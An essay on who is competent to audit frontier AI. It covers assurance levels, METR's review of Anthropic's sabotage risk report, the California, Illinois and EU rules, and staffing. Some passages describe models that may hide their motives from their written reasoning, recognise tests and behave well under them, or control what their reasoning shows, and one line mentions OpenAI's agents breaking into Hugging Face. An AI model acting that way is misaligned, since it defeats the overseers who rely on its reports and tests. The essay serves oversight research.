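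Configuration drift happens when the system in use differs from the version the auditor saw. The model may be identical, but a company can give it a new tool, relax a filter or change its instructions. For instance, an auditor might test a model without internet access on Monday, and the company might connect it to the internet on Thursday.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "non-compositional safety" for the problem that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation, yet help with it when a user splits the task into harmless-looking pieces. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying abilities.

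In a boundary mismatch, the company protects its public service well but leaves something more important exposed, such as the model itself. Thieves who copied the model could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had admired. At least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Auditors often make these errors because the parts of a company that are easiest to examine aren't always the riskiest. An overseer can catch several of the errors by asking, "Which of your systems is this true of, and when did you last check?"

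Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
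| 2: Moderate | Months at least, with a partial view of the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company did not disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception and compromised hardware |
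| 4: Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they regarded level 1 as the best current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if somebody invested in the necessary technology soon, but they were very unsure.

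The levels make it harder to exaggerate an audit. After three weeks at level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An adviser who tells the board that the model "can't do cyberattacks" is presenting the result of a limited search as a general fact. But the levels mainly describe how much auditors can see and for how long, and an incompetent auditor could waste excellent access. Brundage and colleagues want accredited auditors from level 2 upwards. Even at level 3, they assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so an overseer still has to find that auditor.

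### METR's review of a sabotage report

METR examined a safety claim in roughly this way after Bowman and colleagues argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broke the argument into its parts. The conclusion rested on three general claims: that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic also considered nine routes to a catastrophe, such as corrupting the training data of later models.

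For each part, METR asked whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the risk was low. Its published review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. METR also advised Anthropic to state more clearly which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

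Some of the objections show what a practitioner notices. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into misbehaving as a sign that its abilities were limited. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. METR also thought Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as running it 1,000 times and choosing the most common answer, though it did not think this would make the model dangerous. Anthropic (2025) had itself warned in the report that it was not highly confident in its efforts to draw out the model's sabotage abilities.

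Anthropic had also given auditors models with planted faults, and the auditors had found the faults. METR pointed out that these faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that the auditors would find something subtle or rare.

The most serious disagreement was over written reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model could hardly hide dangerous motives without planning how to do so, and that this planning would appear in its writing. METR answered that training could make a model leave out its motives from habit, without planning to. In Google's run a year later, training made a model say less about its shortcuts. This provides some support for METR, but it doesn't show that a model would hide lasting goals in the same way.

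METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not directly punished the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR knew which reassuring answer to doubt, as Collins did when he asked Barish about the prototype.

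For its review, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had spoken to only one. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models, and it could not publish the answers to its list. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the review seems closer to level 1 than level 2, because METR still relied heavily on what the company told it.

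METR's later reviews varied in depth and sometimes covered different versions of a report. In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revision it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). At the time, METR still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again assesses the information and the reasoning separately. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight", whereas METR received extensive non-public data for its review of automated research. An overseer who hears that "METR reviewed it" should therefore ask which version METR read and what else it saw.

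### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case on the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years.

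In *The Nimrod Review*, his 2009 report for the government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. Someone with no knowledge of fuel systems could have counted the unresolved hazards by reading those reports.

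The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar danger in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't check an organisation's work directly, so they check its system for controlling the work. The organisation then learns to produce records that satisfy them. Power argued that audits can become "rituals of verification" that reassure people without showing whether the work is any good. When an audit fails, people tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing can do the job.

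An AI auditor could easily slip into such a ritual. She might confirm that the company held a meeting before releasing a model, that the right people signed the form and that every alarm has a ticket number, all without opening a transcript. Someone who only performs expertise could do this work as well as a real expert. But Power described a tendency, which audits can avoid. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, catch auditors who approve accounts without enough evidence.

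Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases themselves. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and start early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

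Defenders reply that the failures come from bad safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist who developed a widely used way of drawing safety arguments, had already listed common failures in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), including cases written to excuse a finished design and cases that are filed away and never used. To address bias, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that the writers of a case record "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and answer each one.

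Defenders can also point out that a company relies on assumptions whether or not it writes them down, and that critics can attack only the ones they can see. METR's review supports this, since METR could hardly have disputed Anthropic's argument about hidden motives if Anthropic had published only its conclusion. But defeaters are a weaker answer to Leveson if the company chooses them, because it may choose ones it can easily rebut. An overseer could instead have a second team choose them and make the best case that the system is unsafe. The defenders also leave Leveson's complaint about the lack of evidence largely unanswered, because nobody has shown that companies that write safety cases for AI cause less harm than companies that don't.

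### What the documents and tests can miss

A company decides what to write down and what to share. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how a reviewer can at least reveal the gaps. METR could not publish most of its best evidence, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but a reader can't check whether it explains every deletion.

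Documents that a company never shares are harder to notice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose logs at random, compare private documents with public ones, and protect employees who report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026, hoping to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. This access should make omissions easier to find, but everyone else must still rely on METR's account.

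Tests can mislead even an auditor who sees everything, because models may recognise them. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. In its 2025 review, METR argued that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out this effect on its own alignment tests.

An overseer might ask whether the model behaved differently when it did not suspect a test. If the model suspected a test in 95% of 500 runs, only 25 runs would be left for that comparison, and even those might be misleading. METR warned that a model could learn to recognise tests without reasoning about it, and then nothing it wrote would show that it had recognised one.

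Sometimes nobody has invented the right test yet. Cheng points out that Google's earlier model Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for it did not exist. A careful safety case written then could have answered all five questions well while relying on the model's written reasoning.

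The five questions are also easy to learn, so a performer can ask them and a company can prepare for them. Kelly warned that the people who have to challenge a safety case may lack the skills to do it. Any director can ask what fell by 61%, but probably only someone who has trained models would ask whether the penalty had applied to the model's reasoning. The questions are most useful for finding the assumptions a claim depends on. The overseer can then take each important assumption to an evaluator who has passed a test on that kind of work.

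## What current laws and standards require of auditors

The AI audit laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026, and the European Union's code for developers of the most capable models, accept evidence of auditors' competence such as a degree, years of experience, a written description of methods or a history of hiring the right people. None of them requires auditors to pass a practical test, and most leave someone else to decide how much evidence is enough.

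### California's designation and its registry

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a status that auditors can apply for, and AB 1405 creates a registry that many of them will have to join.

California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an AI auditor that the state has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, whether it employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise" (the law does not define "sufficient"), how it manages conflicts of interest,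 and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

Applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed methods, and supply documents that let the agency check their claims. Someone performing expertise could write a good application, especially with help from AI. But the agency writes the application requirements, so it could probably add a practical exam without a new law.

The rule on independence will also need interpretation. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but it may not have any "operational" dependence on that company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units by which companies charge for model use, and that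 OpenAI paid for the credits. The agency will have to decide whether free credits on that scale count as payment, dependence or neither.

SB 813 makes hiring an IVO voluntary but gives companies a reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit followed a recognised standard.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may carry out audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or perform a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks might therefore not count.

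To register, an auditor must list any relevant certificates or accreditations it holds, describe itself in up to 500 words and submit its standard procedure. No certificate is required. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. That explanation could be very useful to an overseer because it might show whether the auditor has ever measured how often it is wrong, but an auditor that makes no claims about accuracy does not have to provide one.

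Each audit team must "collectively" have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise. This is sensible, since few people are good at every part of the work. However, the auditor judges its own team, and the agency investigates only when somebody reports a problem.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its standards on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules forbid accountants to take on work they can't do competently, but an accountant's licence is no evidence that its holder can read a model's transcripts. If the agency later adopts a practical test, accountants might be exempt from that too, depending on whether "all applicable professional standards", which they must follow, includes the agency's own.

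### What Illinois means by competence

Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York imposes a comparable duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The bill passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It does not state that those people must work on the audit in question. Lawyers' summaries make this requirement sound stronger than it is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety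 of frontier models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety".

An accountancy firm that had once hired a frontier safety specialist could therefore argue that it had the required experience. A firm that can't tell genuine from performed expertise might also have years of experience employing people who only appear to be experts.

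The firm would still have to be competent to do the audit, but the audit covers the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and published them on time, without being able to judge whether the thresholds were sensible.

Other parts of the law make a weak auditor easier to spot. The audit report must list everyone who took part and describe the methods and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If it leaves the names in, anyone can check whether the team included someone who has tested a frontier model. The auditor is also entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking.

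The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provision names nobody to approve that choice beforehand. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to have the required audit. If the attorney general argued that an incompetent auditor's work did not count, a court would have to decide what "demonstrated competence" means, and would face much the same difficulty as the judges who had to apply *Daubert*.

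### Europe's code and the voluntary standards

The most specific list of qualifications is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, as explained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter comes from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that carry out a developer's model evaluations. They should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk under study, and any of these can indicate that expertise:

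- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is widely used or has appeared in a peer-reviewed publication
- three years of applied experience in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience in fields with transferable knowledge.

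Of the three credentials, having designed an evaluation method is the best evidence of skill because it requires contributory expertise, although a method's popularity doesn't prove that it works. Three years of experience is the weakest, since years in a job barely predict how well people do it. Industry lobbyists asked for the credentials to be removed from the draft code, arguing that they were too detailed and undervalued diverse expertise.

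Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. The appendix does not specify a degree or a number of years of experience.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers can skip outside evaluation if their model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if they could not secure a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The second exemption gives a reluctant developer a reason to interpret "qualified" very strictly, because it is easier to say that no evaluator was available when fewer people qualify.

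The European Commission also selects a scientific panel to advise on enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the panel's members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI, to be independent of AI providers, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Only someone who can judge a candidate's past work can tell from it whether the candidate is accurate and objective.

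ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, is for firms that certify companies' systems for managing AI. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires each firm to set competence criteria for its auditors and check that the auditors meet them. Suggested methods include reviewing records, interviewing auditors, watching them work and giving them exams. An accreditation body can then check the certifier. These requirements come closer than the statutes to testing people, but the competence they cover is in management systems, meaning policies, responsibilities and records. An auditor could be excellent at assessing those and still not know why a model failed all 40 tasks in a cyberattack test.

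The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1. It complements rules about qualifications because it mainly covers the conditions for a credible outside evaluation, which are independence, access and transparency. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter on the forum's website supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

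The table compares what each text accepts as proof of competence.

| Text | Accepted proof of competence | Who judges it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | "Sufficient technical expertise", qualifications and a statement of methods | The state agency | Voluntary; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | A team that collectively has the skills; any certificates held; a written procedure | The auditor, unless somebody complains | Registration compulsory for covered audits from 1 January 2029 |
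| SB 315 (Illinois) | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring frontier safety experts | The developer, and a court if the attorney general sues | Yearly audits compulsory from 2028 |
| EU code, evaluation teams | A doctorate or publications, an evaluation method, three years' experience, or an equivalent | The developer, at first | Voluntary |
| EU code, outside evaluators | Expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models | The developer, at first | Voluntary, with two exemptions |
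| EU scientific panel | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | The European Commission | Required by the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier's own criteria, checked through records, interviews, observation or exams | The certifier, then an accreditation body | Voluntary |
| AEF-1 | Mainly sets conditions for the evaluation, not qualifications | The parties to the evaluation | Voluntary |

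None of these texts requires an auditor to show how often its conclusions have been wrong.

### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, raised a similar complaint before SB 813 became law. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, BSA (2026) objected that the bill set "few objective minimum qualifications" for IVOs. Applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience in AI assessment, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independent validation of their methods. Yet a state designation would make them look credible to customers, courts and the public.

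The criticism of the wording is fair, because two officials could read "sufficient technical expertise" and reach opposite decisions about the same applicant without misreading the law. Of the four missing requirements, independent validation of methods would help most, since it could reveal an auditor's error rate. The value of accreditation would depend on how well the accreditor checks auditors.

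A record of comparable work would help much less, because mistakes in AI audits rarely become public. Suppose a good auditor reaches the wrong conclusion in 5% of audits and a bad one in 30%, and that only one mistake in 20 becomes public. After ten audits, the good auditor has a 98% chance of a spotless public record, and the bad one has an 86% chance. A spotless record would therefore multiply the odds that an auditor is good by only about 1.13.

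BSA also has an interest in the outcome. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accountancy firm EY. Companies that build AI would bear the cost of audits, while minimum experience and accreditation requirements would favour large, established audit firms over new ones. BSA preferred companies to run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments, which would not involve outside auditors. It also called a state scheme premature because auditing methods were still developing. That argument weakens its demand for a track record, since few auditors can have a long one in such a young field.

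Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA opposed both California bills, while OpenAI, a BSA member, supported both. BSA (2025) had opposed AB 1405 a year earlier. Its point about minimum qualifications could still be right, but a legislator had reason to ask whether BSA wanted better criteria or no scheme at all.

The main argument for letting an agency set the criteria is that it can update them quickly. A law that described a competent evaluator in 2026 might be out of date by 2028, and changing it would take another vote. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change. New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows the risk of writing technical details into law. It requires auditors to measure bias with a particular ratio, but a tool can do well on that ratio and still be bad at picking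 suitable candidates.

An agency can also get the criteria wrong, because its staff face the novice-expert problem themselves when they judge other people's expertise. SB 813 requires them to convene working groups that include "AI safety experts" and engineers from competing AI companies, but it does not define an AI safety expert. The agency will have to choose between rival groups of experts before it has written any criteria. The engineers may know the most about the models, but they work for companies that IVOs will assess.

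### Disagreement over who should certify

People who already do this work are not much closer to agreement. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Almost all thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but many suggested that their own organisation should provide it. The interviewees included people who train or certify auditors, so some would gain customers if others took their advice.

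They did generally agree that a government or a national accreditation scheme should support certification. One proposed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which already accredits bodies such as medical laboratories. Two wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke professional norms. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted public body, groups that put their own interests before the field's could capture the industry.

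Some interviewees doubted that certificates would work as intended. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that "it's hard to know which". A client who can't judge an auditor may not be able to judge the auditor's certificate either. Another interviewee pointed out that people with a lot of practical experience don't need a certificate. If those people ignore a new certificate, holding it could become a sign of inexperience.

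ISO/IEC 42001, the standard companies must meet to earn the certificates that ISO/IEC 42006 governs, often requires only that a process exist. One auditor said that for some criteria a company could comply "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Some interviewees thought that adopting imperfect standards would still give the field momentum, while others feared that it would turn audits into symbolic exercises.

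Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and many of the interviewees worked on ordinary AI systems, not frontier models. One interviewee thought that methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, a general certificate in AI auditing would be poor evidence that its holder could assess a frontier developer.

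### Who would inspect the auditors

AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The comparison suggests they also need an inspectorate like the PCAOB, as Brundage and colleagues proposed. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a similar body, the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems, set procedures for suspending auditors and decided which of them qualified as IVOs.

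Legislators removed the commission from the bill on 24 August 2026, just over two weeks before Newsom signed it. Six days after the signing, the summary on GovBuddy's page still described the commission as part of the law, although the full text on the same page did not mention it. An adviser who had read only the summary could have given a board a fluent but wrong account of who will oversee AI auditors in California.

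The Government Operations Agency, which inherited some of the commission's work, must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These procedures must cover misleading audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. IVOs must report to the agency every year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require them to report their mistakes.

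Neither California law requires the agency to inspect a regular sample of audits, as the PCAOB does. Under AB 1405, the agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a report of a violation, but few people may be able to report one. A company is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and the law requires the auditor to give its audit report only to that company. The auditor's employees are the most likely to report a violation, and the law protects them from retaliation. If the agency concludes that a licensed accountant has broken the rules, it must refer the case to the state's accountancy board, whose investigators may know even less about AI.

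A dedicated inspectorate could check randomly selected audits and test whether auditors catch deliberately planted errors. It would need people who could do the audits themselves, so it would compete with auditors and AI companies for the same few specialists. It would also need the power to see confidential evidence.

California may still set stricter rules. In September 2026 Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies developing the most powerful models, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. Johnson reported that their recommendations were due in November. A definition would give the agency a standard for testing applicants, especially if it specified which faults a competent auditor should be able to find.

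## Staffing regulators, audit teams and boards

California's Government Operations Agency will need people who can judge auditors, the auditors will need people who can judge models, and company boards will need directors who can understand both. All of them will recruit from the same small field. There are too few leading evaluators to fill most of these posts, so overseers have to decide which ones need that level of knowledge.

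### Which jobs need which expertise

Contributory expertise matters most in jobs that produce technical evidence or check someone else's. If a regulator wants to rerun a company's cyberattack test, or find out whether a low score came from a weak model or a crashed tool, it needs somebody who has built such tests.

Interactional expertise is enough for people who weigh evidence from several specialties, such as the head of a regulator's technical team or the auditor who signs an opinion. Hardly anyone has trained large models, defended networks and also handled dangerous viruses, so these people will mostly be judging work they could not do themselves. They need to notice when a specialist's answer is incomplete and know whom to ask next.

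Lawyers, accountants, investigators and the staff who check for conflicts of interest need neither kind of expertise. A former tax inspector might be the best person on a team at noticing when two engineers describe the same meeting differently. The danger is that after a year of meetings with engineers she will pick up their vocabulary, and colleagues will start asking her whether a model is safe.

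The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would set a higher standard. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team's expertise should mirror the development team's role for role, because auditors can't audit a role their own team lacks. He has a point, since an engineer who built a monitor can easily satisfy questioners who have never built one. But taken literally, his rule would require a specialist for every job in a large company. For many roles, an audit team probably only needs someone who can ask good questions and call in a practitioner when an answer sounds wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise.

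### A proposed team for one audit

No law or standard prescribes the team proposed below. It would audit the claim that a company's monitoring keeps the risk of sabotage by its models low, and it would have the access that Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level requires.

| Role | Expertise | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor, who signs the opinion | Interactional, in evaluation and security | Spoken questioning by working evaluators, then a written ruling on a file about which two specialists disagree |
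| Two model evaluators | Contributory, in evaluation | A seeded-error test, then rebuilding one of the company's tests |
| Security specialist | Contributory, in security | Getting past a practice monitor within a day |
| Statistician | Contributory in statistics, interactional in evaluation | Finding misleading percentages, and estimating results that the examiner already knows |
| Challenger, who argues that the claim is false | Interactional, in evaluation | Finding the false assumption in a persuasive safety case |
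| Interviewer | Neither | Mock interviews with people whose stories conflict with the records |
| Conflicts officer, who works outside the team | Neither | Finding an undeclared interest in a set of sample disclosures |

An audit of a claim about biological weapons would need a biologist with laboratory experience, alongside or instead of the security specialist. The team should also include an interviewer. Chiodo thinks auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR wanted more interviews than it got for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

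The weak point of this design is the lead auditor, who could overrule a specialist without fully understanding the objection. The audit report should therefore include any specialist's dissent, in the specialist's own words, next to the lead's opinion.

The first examiners also have to be tested, at a point when nobody has yet qualified to test them. A regulator could invite 12 volunteers from rival groups, each of whom would write two files with planted faults and attempt the 22 written by the others. An administrator with no knowledge of AI could mark the answers, because each volunteer would have to supply proof of the faults they planted, such as the original log from which they had deleted nine days. The six best scorers would become examiners for a year, but only if they had clearly beaten well-read outsiders on the same files, because the best six could still be bad if all 12 were.

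This would stop the regress only for faults that somebody can prove. The volunteers cannot plant a fault that none of them has thought of, and they cannot test each other on whether a model is hiding an ability if nobody knows the answer. For such judgements, the regulator would have to rely on the opinions of people who had done well at easier tasks, and it should say so when it publishes their names.

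### Too few people

Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong auditing regime. The most demanding plan she describes is part of the Mass Wins Act, which Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating in November 2026. It would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the necessary skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem insurmountable.

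Several organisations already do work similar to the audits Illinois requires, but none has had to do it for every large developer on a fixed timetable. Bramwell (2026) exaggerates slightly in claiming, in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, including about 15 interviews. If a law like the Massachusetts plan covered six developers, and each needed three evaluations of that size a year, the total would be about 500 person-weeks, or 11 people working 45 weeks a year. METR was answering only one broad question, so if each evaluation had to answer four, the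 work would take about 44 people.

Forty-four people is not many for a national regime, and a government could afford to pay them. But they would all need experience that AI companies also want, and a dozen resignations could halt the programme. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were drafting a federal bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough outside organisations could take over. Until then, the government would have to find those people itself.

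In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff of all kinds, but public pay makes it difficult to hire experienced practitioners. The institute offered its most senior specialists up to £145,000 that year, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000 before equity. Some leading researchers accept lower pay for the sake of the work. Geoffrey Irving became the institute's chief scientist after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A regulator can't count on many people making that choice, so it may do better to pay a few practitioners at market rates than to hire a large team that can't check AI developers' work.

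Brundage and colleagues estimate that the least expensive audits cost $300,000 to $600,000. Computing alone can cost that much. METR's token bill for the Hugging Face investigation was $400,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million fragments of files, and METR used AI models to help read them. It had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. AI can therefore ease the shortage of readers, but auditors still have to find out how often it misread something, and that takes the same people who are scarce. A regulator could at least pay for the computing itself, so that auditors don't depend on the company for it.

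### Two regulators that relied on the companies

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a false reading from a single sensor caused the flight-control system MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft with the help of Boeing employees it authorised to check compliance on its behalf. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

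The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported on the certification of the 737 MAX in October 2019. It did not object to delegation, provided that the regulator stays closely involved. But too few FAA specialists had taken part, and the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had also given information about the system in fragments to separate groups, so an FAA engineer could have fully understood the fragment she received and still missed the danger.

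In September 2020, a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result he considered "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. More engineers would not have helped much in those cases, because the FAA already had people who understood the problem. Congress later required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer picks to act for the agency, instead of leaving the choice to the company.

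Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had less expertise of its own and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 was man-made, and that the industry had captured the regulator, partly because the power companies knew more than it did. A separate government inquiry criticised the practice of moving officials to new posts every few years, which gave them little time to learn the subject.

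The regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, but it gave the regulator that estimate only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. A more expert regulator might have asked for the calculation years earlier. It would also have needed the power and the will to act on the answer, and the commission found little sign that the actual regulator had either. The new regulator Japan set up in 2012 has a rule against staff returning to the ministries that promote nuclear energy.

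Both cases are famous failures, and inquiries do not study the regulators that relied on companies without harm resulting. The two failures are still a warning for AI oversight, where companies also hold most of the knowledge and write most of the documents. As a modest safeguard, the regulator could keep a small team that picks a few of a company's tests each year, without notice, and reruns them from the beginning.

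### Experts with something to lose

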